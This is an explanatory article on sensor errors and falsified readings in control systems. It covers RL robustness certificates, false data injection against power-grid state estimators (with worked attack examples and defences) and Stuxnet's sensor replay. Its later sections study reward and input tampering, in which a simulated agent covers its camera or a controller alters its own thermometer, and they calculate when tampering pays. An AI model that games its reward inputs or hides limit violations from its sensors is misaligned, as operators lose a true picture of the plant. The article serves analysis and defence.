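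With three possible actions, a ten-step tree has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths, but Wu and colleagues' program explored less than 0.01 per cent of the full tree because small errors change few decisions. Neither ordinary training nor standard adversarial training produced agents with a meaningful certificate. Hardening the whole agent and also training the position network to stay accurate under errors gave the best balance of reward and certified safety.

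This kind of certificate covers constant bias as well as noise. If ε is at least 0.3, the error sequences it covers include a reading that is always 0.3 degrees low. But the certificate holds only while the error stays within ε. Drift eventually exceeds that bound, just as it uses up a fixed safety margin, and the proof, though still correct, no longer applies to the plant. A stuck sensor can exceed the bound within hours, because its error grows as the water temperature moves away from the stuck reading. If it sticks at 43 and the water warms to 47, the error is −4. A missing value that software records as zero produces an even larger error. Wu and colleagues trained their agents against changes of one to three brightness levels out of 255, far less than mud on the lens would cause.

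Wu and colleagues certified 5, 10 or 15 steps from a known starting state. In a plant whose controller acts every five minutes, that would cover at most 75 minutes. Each renewal of the certificate would need a new known state, which a biased thermometer cannot provide.

Engineers can handle other kinds of fault without knowing a bound on their size. *Safe Learning Control with Optimality and Stability Guarantees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers faults in actuators, the motors and valves that carry out commands. Its method uses a quantity such as k/(u − x), which grows to infinity as the true state x approaches its limit u, so the correction eventually exceeds any finite disturbance, even one of unknown size. The method depends on an accurate x. If a thermometer reads 2 degrees low, the formula gives only k/2 when the water reaches its limit of 45 degrees, and it becomes infinite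 only at 47.

### Three places where an error can enter

A sensor error can affect what the policy sees, the cost used to train it and the cost used to judge the result. In the simulated experiments, the error affects only what the policy sees.

| Case | What the policy sees | Cost in training | Cost used to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, ordinary agents | False during the test | True | True |
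| Liu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, hardened agents | False in training and in the test | True | True |
| Wu and colleagues, certificates | False image | From the true state | From the true state |
| The chiller plant of 2021 | Sensor reading | Sensor reading | Sensor reading |

Suppose a thermometer reads 2 degrees low and the water must not exceed 45 degrees. If the faulty readings go only to the policy and the training cost uses the true temperature, the agent incurs a cost whenever it lets the reading rise above 43. It learns to keep the reading at or below 43, so the error does no lasting harm. If the training cost uses the same faulty readings, the agent lets the water reach 47 degrees, and only an accurate instrument in the final test would reveal this.

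Adversarial training in these papers relies on a true cost signal, which the chiller plant did not have. A plant could provide one by training for a period with a recently calibrated reference thermometer, whose readings are used to calculate the cost but are hidden from the policy. Wu and colleagues consider it natural to assume that developers know the true state during training, because they should log and label that phase carefully anyway. This assumption is reasonable for a car in a simulator but harder to meet when a controller keeps learning for months from a building's own sensors.

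### Corrupted costs during training

Research on corrupted training signals mostly concerns rewards. In bandit problems, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In one branch of this research, an adversary falsifies some of those payoffs. The guarantees limit how much reward the learner loses, and the loss grows with the amount of corruption. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) notes that this work, and its extension to reinforcement learning, does not address whether the learner satisfies constraints.

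Papers often assume a known limit on the corruption. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), each completed run gets one yes-or-no label. An adversary who sees the correct labels may reverse up to C of them in total, and the learner knows C. This assumption suits occasional false labels better than a miscalibrated thermometer. A plant that records "limit kept" or "limit broken" every five minutes produces 8,640 labels in 30 days. If the water is between 45 and 47 degrees for a third of that time and the thermometer reads 2 degrees low, the plant wrongly records "limit kept" 2,880 times.

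Agents can also underestimate costs during training when every sensor is accurate. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) identifies underestimating future costs as a key reason agents break constraints while learning. Its remedy is to store the unsafe states an agent has visited and add a cost when the agent comes near them again. A sensor that reads two degrees low would weaken this remedy too, because water at 46 degrees would read as 44 and never be stored as unsafe.

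The same problem can arise in building control. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) trains a controller for eight zones with a reward that combines energy use and a comfort penalty. The penalty is zero between 20 and 26°C and grows by one unit per degree outside that range. If a zone's thermometer read 2 degrees low, the room could get uncomfortably hot in summer, up to 28°C, without a penalty. In winter, the same fault would produce a penalty of 2 in a room at 20°C. The controller could remove that penalty by heating the room to 22°C, which would waste energy.

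*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026) includes measurement noise and errors in the grid model in its tests of a learned controller for power grids. A classifier first predicts whether a voltage or flow limit will be violated, and a learned policy then decides how much power to cut. The evaluation uses a real network layout with synthetic operating situations and counts both the violations avoided and the side effects of cutting power. If a low reading causes the classifier in such a design to miss an approaching violation, the policy may never act, however robust it is to false readings.

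## False data injection: readings that pass the power grid's error checks

A transmission grid has more meters than its operators need. The surplus lets a computer check whether the readings are consistent with one another, a check the simulated robots in the previous experiments could not do. Power engineers designed it to catch faulty meters, and it works well when a single meter is wrong. In 2009 three computer scientists proved that someone who knows the layout of the grid can alter several readings together without changing the result of the check.

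### Estimating the state of a small grid

A bus is a point where lines meet and where generators or customers may connect. The flow on a line depends mainly on the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends. A voltage angle describes how far the alternating voltage at one bus runs ahead of or behind the voltage at another. In a linear approximation that engineers call the DC power flow model, the flow from bus i to bus j is

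(θᵢ − θⱼ)/Xᵢⱼ,

where θ is the voltage angle and X is the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. The angles make up the state of the grid, because anyone who knows all of them can calculate every flow.

Suppose three buses form a triangle, and each line between them has a reactance of 1. A generator at bus 1 supplies customers at buses 2 and 3. In units of 100 megawatts, the flows are 0.9 on line 1-2, 1.1 on line 1-3 and 0.2 on line 2-3. Line 1-3 has a limit of 1.0, so it is 10 per cent over. The flows depend only on differences between angles, so θ₁ can be set to zero, which makes θ₂ = −0.9 and θ₃ = −1.1.

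Each of the three lines has a flow meter, but there are only two unknown angles, so one reading is redundant. The total angle difference between bus 1 and bus 3 is the same along both routes. Since the lines have equal reactances, the flow on line 1-3 must equal the sum of the other two flows. The true flows pass this check, since 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1.

For a grid of any size, the linear model is

z = Hx + e.

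Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n angles and e is the list of the meters' errors. H is a matrix with one row per meter, and the grid's layout and reactances determine its entries. For the triangle, the rows of H are (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1).

The estimator looks for the angles that fit the readings best. In the usual method, weighted least squares, these are the angles x̂ that minimise

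Σ (zᵢ − (Hx̂)ᵢ)²/σᵢ²,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of meter i's error, so precise meters count for more. The solution is x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where W is a diagonal matrix of the weights 1/σᵢ².

The residual is the difference between the actual readings and those predicted from the estimated state, r = z − Hx̂. The standard test raises an alarm if the norm of the residual, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, exceeds a threshold τ. If the meters' errors are normally distributed, the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by its meter's variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so engineers can choose τ to give a tolerable rate of false alarms.

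### One wrong meter

Suppose the meter on line 1-3 reads 0.15 too low. The readings are now 0.9, 0.95 and 0.2, which are inconsistent because 0.9 + 0.2 is 1.1, not 0.95. If all three meters are equally precise, least squares spreads the gap of 0.15 evenly and estimates flows of 0.85, 1.00 and 0.15. The residuals are 0.05, −0.05 and 0.05, and their norm is √(3 × 0.05²), or about 0.087.

Whether this triggers an alarm depends on how noisy the meters normally are. With σ = 0.02 and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is 0.039, so the error triggers an alarm. With σ = 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.098 and the same error goes undetected. The operator then gets an estimate of 1.00 for line 1-3, exactly at the limit, while the true flow is 1.1.

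The three residuals are equally large, so they cannot be used to identify the faulty meter. A fourth meter, at bus 1, would help. If it shows the generator's output of 2.0, the residuals become 0 for line 1-2, −0.10 for line 1-3, 0.05 for line 2-3 and 0.05 for the generator. A common procedure is to adjust each residual for how much it normally varies, remove the reading with the largest adjusted residual, and repeat the calculation. Here it removes the faulty reading for line 1-3, and the remaining three readings give the correct flow of 1.1 on that line.

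### The injection theorem

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, considered an attacker who adds a list of changes a to the readings. They proved that if the original readings pass the residual test, the altered ones also pass whenever

a = Hc

for some list of numbers c. The proof takes two steps. Adding Hc to the readings adds (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc to the estimate, which simplifies to c, so the new estimate is x̂ + c. The new residual is therefore

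(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the old residual. The size of c does not matter, and neither does the threshold.

The altered readings are what the same meters would have given if the grid had been in the state x + c. The residual test can reveal readings that fit no possible state, but these fit the state x + c. The proof does not depend on who changes the readings, so it would also apply to a controller that could alter its own readings.

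In the triangle, let c raise the angle at bus 3 by 0.15 and leave bus 2 unchanged. Then Hc is (0, −0.15, −0.15), so the attack lowers the readings of lines 1-3 and 2-3 by 0.15 each.

| Readings | Line 1-2 | Line 1-3 (limit 1.0) | Line 2-3 | Norm of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True flows | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Line 1-3 lowered by 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.087 |
| Lines 1-3 and 2-3 both lowered by 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

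In the last row, 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, so the readings agree exactly. The overloaded line appears to be 5 per cent below its limit.

The generator meter makes the attack harder. With all four meters, lowering the readings of lines 1-3 and 2-3 again leaves a residual with a norm of 0.087. But the largest residual, after the usual adjustment, now belongs to the generator's meter, which is correct. A program that discards that meter's reading is left with three readings that are consistent but wrong. Power engineers already knew that several related errors could make a good meter look like the bad one, and they developed better ways of finding the bad meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter point out that these methods still use the residual test to decide whether anything is wrong.

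To pass the test with the generator's meter in place, an attacker would have to alter all three flow readings, to 1.05, 0.95 and −0.10. Demand then appears to be 1.15 instead of 0.7 at bus 2, and 0.85 instead of 1.3 at bus 3. The total is still 2.0, but an operator might well notice that 0.45 of it seems to have moved from bus 3 to bus 2.

### Faults that leave no residual

An ordinary fault can have the same effect if the faulty meter has no redundancy. Without the meter on line 2-3, the triangle has two readings and two unknown angles, so some pair of angles fits any two readings exactly. If the meter on line 1-3 drifts down to 0.95, the estimator calculates that line 2-3 carries 0.05, and the residual is zero. Engineers call a meter critical if the estimator cannot determine the state without it, and the residual test cannot detect any error in a critical meter.

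Redundant meters can also fail unnoticed if their errors happen to have the form Hc, which is always the case when every meter is wrong by the same factor. If every meter in the triangle reads 10 per cent low, the readings are 0.81, 0.99 and 0.18, which add up correctly and put line 1-3 just inside its limit. A wrong conversion constant in shared software could cause this. As with the sensors that hung in one pipe at Taum Sauk, comparing the meters with each other would not reveal the error.

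Small errors pass the check in any case. With three meters, σ = 0.02 and no other errors, a single reading can drift by 0.068 before the residual reaches the threshold of 0.039. In their 2011 journal article, Liu, Ning and Reiter study false data that exploits this tolerance by leaving a residual small enough to pass for normal noise.

### How many meters an attacker would need

Liu, Ning and Reiter tested their method on the IEEE test systems, standard grid models that researchers use for comparison. The largest they used has 300 buses and 1,122 meters.

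| Aim in the 300-bus system | Meters to alter, out of 1,122 |
|---|---|
| Any wrong estimate | 4 |
| A chosen error in one state variable, while others may change | at most 27 |
| A chosen error in one state variable, with all others unchanged | about 10 in most cases, always fewer than 40 |
| Chosen errors in ten state variables | 55 to 140 |

The numbers are low because most buses have only a few neighbours. Changing the estimated angle at one bus affects only the meters at that bus, on its lines and at the buses next to it, so most entries of H are zero. The attacker's success depends heavily on which meters they control. An attacker who controlled 30 per cent of the meters, picked at random, had a chance of about 0.6 of being able to build any undetectable change in the 300-bus system and 0.1 in a 118-bus system.

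The attacker needs to know H and alter the chosen readings before they enter the calculation. Liu, Ning and Reiter call these strong requirements in the longer journal article, *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011). A grid's layout changes often because of daily maintenance and unexpected outages, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in substations with physical protection. Liu and colleagues add that experienced operators might notice something odd, and that the linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids.

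The first condition is harder to meet than it sounds. In August 2003, a single line with an outdated status made MISO's estimator fail on genuine measurements. False data calculated from an outdated layout would leave a residual for the same reason. Later researchers have tried to weaken the condition. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) concerns attacks that do not require knowing the lines' reactances and other parameters.

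### From a false reading to an overloaded line

A false estimate does no physical harm until somebody acts on it. In the triangle, the line was already overloaded and the false data hid the overload. An attacker can also use false data to cause an overload through dispatch, the regular calculation in which a computer chooses the cheapest generator outputs that keep every line within its limit.

Suppose line 1-3 carries exactly its limit of 1.0, and the limit is binding because more power on that line would replace expensive generation elsewhere. False data lowers the estimated flow to 0.85. The dispatch program treats the 0.15 difference as unused capacity and raises the flow until the estimate is back at 1.0. If the attacker maintains the same error, the line then carries 1.15. The formula x = u − e from the cooling plant applies here with u = 1.0 and e = −0.15, and the controller is again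 working as intended.

Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015), in *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*, searched for the worst-case false data injection attack on a 24-bus test system. Their attacker chooses false data to maximize the true flow on a target line after the operator's dispatch program responds. The attacker can make each customer load appear to change only within a set limit, because a large jump would make the operators suspicious.

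With the original line ratings, no attack overloaded any of the 38 lines, even when the attacker controlled every meter. If loads could appear to shift by at most 20 per cent, the attacker could change the flow on a target line by at most 1 per cent. When the researchers halved all the ratings, several lines ran at their limits. In one such case, with apparent load changes of up to 30 per cent, the false data overloaded the target line and three others the attacker had not targeted.

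The ratings were halved, so the test was of a heavily stressed grid. As in the cooling plant, the false readings did harm only when the system was operating at its limits.

### The nonlinear model

Real estimators mostly use the full alternating-current equations, z = h(x) + e, where h is nonlinear. The state then includes the size of each voltage as well as its angle, and the meters also record reactive power, which oscillates between the lines and the equipment without delivering energy. No single formula gives the best fit, so the program starts from a guess and improves it step by step, as *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes. Contingency analysis and dispatch then use the result.

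In the nonlinear model, false data built from the linear model usually leaves a residual. Liang and colleagues note that the linear model ignores reactive power, so the test will detect the false data once the change c is too large. The theorem still has a nonlinear counterpart, in which the attacker replaces the readings with h(x + c), the values the meters would show in the false state, instead of adding Hc. Unlike in the linear model, the required change to the readings depends on the grid's present state, so the attacker has to estimate that state first and keep the estimate current.

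Liang and colleagues showed that an attacker can inject false data that passes the error checks using only the layout and readings of one area of the grid, as long as the false state matches the true one at the area's edge. They designed their attacks with the linear model and then tested them with a nonlinear estimator and nonlinear dispatch. The flows closely followed the linear predictions, although they had to relax some line ratings by hand to get the nonlinear dispatch calculation to work.

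### Why a grid with spare capacity is hard to overload

Two of the same researchers later reached a more reassuring conclusion. In *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated the programs of a modern control room on an artificial 2,000-bus grid laid out over Texas. These programs enforce the N-1 rule, which reserves capacity in case of an outage, so most lines carry much less than they could.

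Chu and colleagues began with attacks that, like those in the earlier work, were designed for an operator who ignores the N-1 rule. The attacker predicted an overload on a transformer running at 77 per cent of its rating, but the transformer's true flow did not change. Its limit was not binding, so lowering its apparent flow did not make the dispatch program send more power through it.

They then gave the attacker complete knowledge of the operator's software, but found no attack that overloaded any of the five most heavily loaded lines while the rest of the grid was intact, even when loads could appear to change by 90 per cent. The attacks could only use up the spare capacity kept for an outage. Of 25 lines that would run above 90 per cent of their emergency rating after a particular failure, the attacks would have pushed 8 past that rating, by 0.4 to 11 per cent, while the operator's own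 analysis showed no violation.

These attacks also required control of far more than ten meters. In one example, the attacker had to falsify the state at 250 buses and control the meters in an area of more than 800 buses, because each load could appear to change by at most 10 per cent. An attacker can corrupt one angle with a few meters, but changing a dispatch program's decision without making the loads look odd takes many small changes.

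Chu and colleagues conclude that physical damage is extremely hard to cause this way. They argue that an attacker who could also cause the necessary outage could trip several lines instead and would not need false data. This is a good argument against the attack as a weapon, but lines also fail by accident, as FirstEnergy's did in August 2003. An attacker who secretly removes the reserve can wait for an accidental failure, and the wait may be short on a hot afternoon when trees near the lines are untrimmed. The result also comes from a single artificial grid in which no line started above 90 per cent of its normal rating.

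Besides overloads, the possible harms include higher operating costs and the loss of the operators' true picture of the grid, according to Xu in *A review of cyber security risks of power systems*.

### Protecting a chosen set of meters

The theorem shows which meters need protection. If an attacker cannot alter certain readings, the entries of Hc for those meters must be zero. With enough protected meters, only c = 0 satisfies this, so no undetectable change is possible. In the triangle, protecting the meters on lines 1-2 and 1-3 is enough, because together they determine both angles.

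Full protection requires securing at least as many meters as there are unknown state variables, or about 300 of the 1,122 meters in the 300-bus system. A utility that cannot afford this can start with the lines closest to their limits. If only the meter on line 1-3 is secure, an attacker can still falsify the other two flows, but cannot make the estimate for line 1-3 wrong without changing the residual. Chu and colleagues suggest encrypting the measurements around vulnerable lines and setting those lines' limits lower than necessary as a safety margin.

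Researchers also rank meters by security index, the smallest number of readings an attacker would have to alter to change a given meter's reading undetected. With three flow meters in the triangle, the index is two for each meter, and adding the generator's meter raises it to three. *Review of Cyber-Physical Attacks in Smart Grids* covers these indices and the choice of meters to protect. Much of this work uses the linear model, and *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) criticizes one of the protection strategies it reviews for doing so. A set of protected meters that is sufficient in the linear model may not be sufficient for a real estimator.

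Encryption and authentication protect a reading on its way to the control room, but they don't detect or correct errors in the meter itself. If a secured meter drifts, its false reading still passes authentication because nobody altered it in transit.

### Synchronised phasor measurements

A phasor measurement unit (PMU) measures the voltage angle at a bus directly, using satellite time so that angles from distant places can be compared. It can provide the redundancy that a critical meter lacks. Suppose a PMU at bus 3 measures the true angle of −1.1, while the altered flow readings in the table imply an angle of −0.95. If the PMU has the same weight as the other meters, the norm of the residual rises from zero to 0.116.

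The estimator, though, treats a PMU reading like any other measurement, with its own row in H. An attacker who can also change that reading to −0.95 passes the test again. *Unobservable False Data Injection Attacks against PMUs* (2018) examines when this is possible. Paudel (2021) describes networks of such devices as tempting targets in *Detecting false data injection attacks against smart grid*.

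PMUs also depend on their clocks. In a 60-hertz grid the voltage completes a cycle every sixtieth of a second, so a clock error of a tenth of a millisecond shifts the measured angle by about 2 degrees. Someone who interferes with the time signal can therefore falsify the measurement without touching the device.

### Deliberately varying the lines

Another defence makes the attacker's knowledge of the grid out of date. Some lines have equipment that can change their effective reactance, and an operator can vary the reactance at times that outsiders do not know. False data calculated from the old H then does not fit the new one.

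A change in reactance that is small enough to be harmless may produce a residual too small to distinguish from noise, while a larger change interferes with the grid's operation. In the triangle, suppose the operator raises the reactance of line 2-3 by 20 per cent, and the attacker, unaware of the change, lowers the readings of lines 1-3 and 2-3 by 0.15 as before. The residual now has a norm of 0.016, far below the alarm threshold of 0.039. Doubling the reactance would raise the norm to 0.061 and trigger the alarm, but it would also push more power onto line 1-3, raising its true flow from 1.10 to 1.15.

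The method does not help with a critical meter, because that meter's reading fits the model whatever the reactance is. It is also less effective against attacks that do not need the line parameters.

*Sensor Scheduling-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks* proposes a related defense, which is to randomly vary which sensors are used in the estimate. In the linear model, this can only catch an attacker who has altered too few readings, because false data that is consistent across all the meters is also consistent across any subset of them.

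### Checking the loads and the noise

The most practical check may be to compare each apparent load with its forecast. In the triangle with four meters, hiding the overload required apparent demand at bus 2 to rise by 64 per cent, from 0.7 to 1.15. Suppose the operator investigates any load that differs by more than 10 per cent from its forecast, and the forecast is right. The attacker can then move at most 0.07 of apparent demand between the two buses, which lowers the reading on line 1-3 by only 0.023. The reading is then 1.08, so the operator still sees an overload. Liang and colleagues recommend checks of this kind, as do Chu and colleagues. The checks depend on an accurate forecast, and forecasts are least reliable on unusual days.

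The October 2026 paper on noise signatures uses a different sign of tampering, which is that false readings generated by a neural network can lack the normal noise of real meters. In the triangle, meters with σ = 0.02 would typically disagree by about 0.035, so a series of readings that always add up perfectly should raise suspicion. But an attacker who adds Hc to genuine readings keeps their noise because, by the theorem, adding Hc leaves the whole residual unchanged.

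Many researchers now train machine learning systems to recognise false data, and a review that the trade publication pv magazine summarised in April 2026 recommends such systems. They need examples to learn from, but almost all the available examples come from simulations.

### What has happened outside simulation

The best-known case of falsified readings in an industrial plant is Stuxnet, a computer worm that infected the controllers of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), the earlier of its two versions was designed to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then played them back in a loop to the plant's own control program, so the operators' screens and the software alarms would have shown a normal process throughout. Langner also suspects that this version changed the calibration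 of the pressure sensors so that the relief valves stayed shut.

Langner found that the later version of Stuxnet, which changed the centrifuges' speed, did not use the earlier version's replay, although accounts often say it did. It stopped the normal control program, which then no longer updated the speeds in the controller's memory, so a display would have kept showing the last values. This is a stale reading, like the flat lines on FirstEnergy's charts, but caused on purpose. Staff might still have heard the change, because the pitch of the machines would have dropped and risen again.

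The replayed readings did not have to satisfy a condition like a = Hc, because all the relevant readings passed through the infected controller and no independent measurement could contradict them. A check for exact repetition might have exposed the replay, because real sensor noise does not repeat itself every 21 seconds.

How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security, in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reports that a major problem in one part of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010 directly affected at least 11 groups of centrifuges. But up to 10 per cent of these machines broke each year even without an attack. Langner writes that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a completely different cause.

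Attacks on power grids have so far used cruder methods than false data injection. In Ukraine, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers in December 2015 by opening circuit breakers remotely, and caused another outage a year later. The attack on Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025 cut off the operators' data but did not falsify it.

False readings can also start at the sensor. In March 2026, pv magazine reported that Mohammad Al Faruque's group at the University of California had run tests using magnetic fields to disturb the current and voltage sensors of solar inverters, the devices that convert a solar plant's output to alternating current. The controller then acts on a wrong value even though nobody has hacked its software, and encryption would not help. Al Faruque said of real attacks, "I am not aware of any reported cases so far", though he thinks most would go unreported.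 His group is developing sensors that resist interference, but they cost more.

As of October 2026, no false data injection attack on a transmission grid's state estimator appears to have been publicly confirmed. The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for most attacks, because a successful one leaves no trace in the residuals and utilities rarely publish their investigations. But a hidden overload would eventually damage a line or make it switch off, and engineers would then compare the records with the physical evidence, as they did after the 2003 blackout. The more likely explanation for the lack of confirmed cases is that the attack requires detailed knowledge and access to many meters, and intruders with that much access have had easier ways to cause an outage.

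## A simulated agent that can cover its own camera: when influencing the reading pays

An attacker on a power grid must first gain access to the meters, but a controller may already be able to change its own readings. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in a small simulated world where an agent can, in effect, tape pictures over its camera lens.

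### Fake diamonds on the lens

The world is a grid of squares with one diamond, one rock and a goal area. The agent pushes objects by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds to the goal area. The reward function, the program that calculates the reward, uses only the latest camera image. It counts the diamonds that the image shows in the goal area, and the camera covers only four squares near the agent.

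One special square adds a fake diamond to the image each time the agent visits it, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, like pictures taped to the lens, until it tries to add a fifth, which clears them all. Since the grid has only one real diamond, an agent that doesn't use fakes can be rewarded for at most one. The agent earns the most reward by covering all four squares of the image with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area without moving the real diamond.

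The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls this input tampering, because the agent manipulates the inputs of its reward function. It distinguishes input tampering from wireheading, in which the agent rewrites the reward function's code, and from feedback tampering, in which it influences the people who train a learned reward function. In the cooling plant, changing the limit in the software from 45 to 50 degrees would be a form of wireheading, while holding ice against the thermometer would be input tampering.

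Everitt and colleagues define input tampering as an agent changing how its observations relate to the facts that matter for the task, beyond the range its designers intended. Turning the camera also changes the image, but it isn't tampering because the designers expect it. An agent can tamper with the input even when the sensor works correctly. A camera with a picture taped over it still shows what is in front of the lens, and a thermometer packed in ice still shows the temperature at its tip.

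### Following the arrows

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows show what affects what. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a graph without loops, with three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, utility nodes are the quantities whose expected sum it maximises, and chance nodes are everything else. A dotted arrow into a decision node shows what information the agent has when it chooses. Calculating with the diagram also requires the probabilities of each chance and utility node's values, given the nodes that point to it.

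In the diamond world, the designers want the agent to earn its reward along the path

action → positions of the diamonds → image → reward.

But there is also the path

action → pictures on the lens → image → reward.

If the cooling plant's controller can affect the thermometer, it has the same two paths to the reading, one through the water temperature and one through the thermometer's condition.

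An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Influencing a node in the causal diagram can therefore be an instrumental goal only if the node lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. If a screen in the plant displays the reading but nobody acts on it, no arrow leads out of the screen, and the controller gains nothing by altering it. If operators start adjusting the plant according to the screen, the diagram needs new arrows, and the controller may gain from altering the screen.

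An arrow means only that one thing may affect another, so a diagram can rule out an incentive to tamper but cannot prove that one exists.

In the diamond world, a dotted arrow also runs from the image to the agent's next action, because the agent navigates with the same camera. If it covers the lens, it loses information, which partly offsets the gain in reward. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could cover that one and still see. Likewise, a controller loses less by tampering with a separate thermometer that only checks the limit than with the one it needs to run the plant.

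### What tampering has to cost

Suppose the plant uses 10 units of energy an hour to keep the water within its limit and 7 units if the water runs 3 degrees over. The controller's score starts at zero and falls by 1 for each unit of energy it uses and by 2 for each degree the reading is above the limit. Altering the reading so that it shows the limit takes k units of energy.

| Option | Energy | Penalty | Cost of altering the reading | Score |
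|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within the limit | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Exceed the limit openly | 7 | 6 | 0 | −13 |
| Exceed the limit and alter the reading | 7 | 0 | k | −7 − k |

The penalty makes open violation score worse than compliance, but tampering scores best whenever k is below 3. Raising the penalty from 2 to 200 per degree lowers the score for open violation to −607 and leaves the scores for compliance and tampering unchanged.

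A higher penalty can even make tampering worthwhile where it was not before. With a penalty of w per degree, open violation scores −7 − 3w, so tampering is the best option only if

k < 3 and k < 3w.

With k at 2 and a penalty of 0.5, open violation scores −8.5, tampering −9 and compliance −10, so the controller exceeds the limit openly. An operator who notices this and raises the penalty to 2 makes tampering the highest-scoring option. The water is still 3 degrees too warm, but the reading no longer shows it.

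A hard constraint on the reading gives the same threshold as a large penalty, because it rules out open violation and leaves the agent two options: complying, at a cost of 10, or tampering, at a cost of 7 + k.

A safety margin makes tampering more attractive. If the agent loses one unit for each degree of cooling and the engineers lower the target by 2 degrees, it loses 12 units by complying honestly. It still loses 7 + k units by tampering, so tampering is now the better option for any k below 5.

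Independent inspections can make compliance score higher than tampering. If an inspector detects tampering with probability p and the controller then loses F units, tampering scores −7 − k − pF. With k = 1 and a 1 per cent chance of detection, compliance scores higher only if F exceeds 200. The inspector needs a separate way to measure the water, because the altered reading looks normal.

### An action, a way to learn its effect, and enough time

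The comparison matters only if the controller has an action that changes the reading without changing the water temperature by the same amount. Engineers can overlook such actions. At Taum Sauk, a learning controller running the pumps might have been able to influence its gauges through the loose pipes, although nobody would have designed it to.

The agent also has to come across the effect or predict it. If it picks at random from ten actions and one of them lowers the reading, it will find that action after ten tries on average. If tampering takes a particular sequence of five actions, the average rises to 100,000 tries. An agent that predicts the results of its actions may need no trials. It could learn from ordinary records that the reading falls when a nearby fan runs, and then plan to run the fan. The planner's safety filter in the 2021 chiller plant would have allowed such an option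 because it compared only predicted readings with the limit.

If tampering involves a one-off loss, it also benefits the agent only over a long enough horizon. Suppose altering the thermometer loses the agent K units once and then saves it 3 units at every step, starting immediately. With a discount factor γ, the total saving is 3/(1 − γ), and the agent tampers if K is below that total. The threshold is 3 for an agent that counts only the present step (γ = 0), 30 for γ = 0.9 and 300 for γ = 0.99. A short horizon therefore prevents tampering that takes many steps to recover the initial loss, but not tampering whose immediate saving exceeds that loss.

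The agent does not need to understand what a sensor is to do any of this. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether an agent would need advanced causal reasoning to exploit such an incentive, and note that agents can often do something well before they understand it.

### Cooling the thermostat instead of the room

A controller can sometimes change a reading using only the equipment's normal functions, without breaking into anything. Suppose a building controller must keep a hall at or below 26°C, as measured by a wall thermostat. Cooling the whole hall takes 10 units of energy an hour. Pointing one cold-air outlet at the thermostat takes 1 unit and brings its reading to 26°C while most of the hall stays at 29°C. Encrypting the reading would not prevent this, because the thermostat correctly measures the air around it.

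Directing cold air is also what the controller is supposed to do, so a rule against touching the sensor would not help. The designers would have to set a limit on how much the temperature at the thermostat may differ from the temperature elsewhere, and they would need more thermometers to enforce that limit.

People have influenced readings in the same way. Li (2018), in *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data*, reported that a water truck was used to improve an air-quality monitor's readings in China. The driver lost their job.

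A milder form is to clean the air mainly near the monitors. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) describes a comparison of satellite data with ground monitors in China, which found that local governments' strategic responses had made the monitors less representative of citywide air. The responses were stronger in cities with pollution reduction targets. The air at the monitors may have been cleaner, so the readings could be accurate there but misleading about the rest of the city. Higher-level regulators often use those readings to reward or punish local officials.

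### The air monitors of Xi'an

In February 2016, one of the 13 state-controlled air-quality stations in the Chinese city of Xi'an moved to the roof of a university building. According to a summary of the resulting court case by InforMEA, an environmental law portal, the head of the district's monitoring unit used the move to obtain a key and memorise the password. He and his staff then stuffed cotton into the samplers, which draw in air for measurement.

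He told the court that the director of the district's environmental protection bureau had ordered him "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings", according to Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018). The court papers list 28 acts of tampering in February and early March. Caixin describes the case as one of a series of scandals in which Chinese environmental officials falsified air data to improve their performance appraisals.

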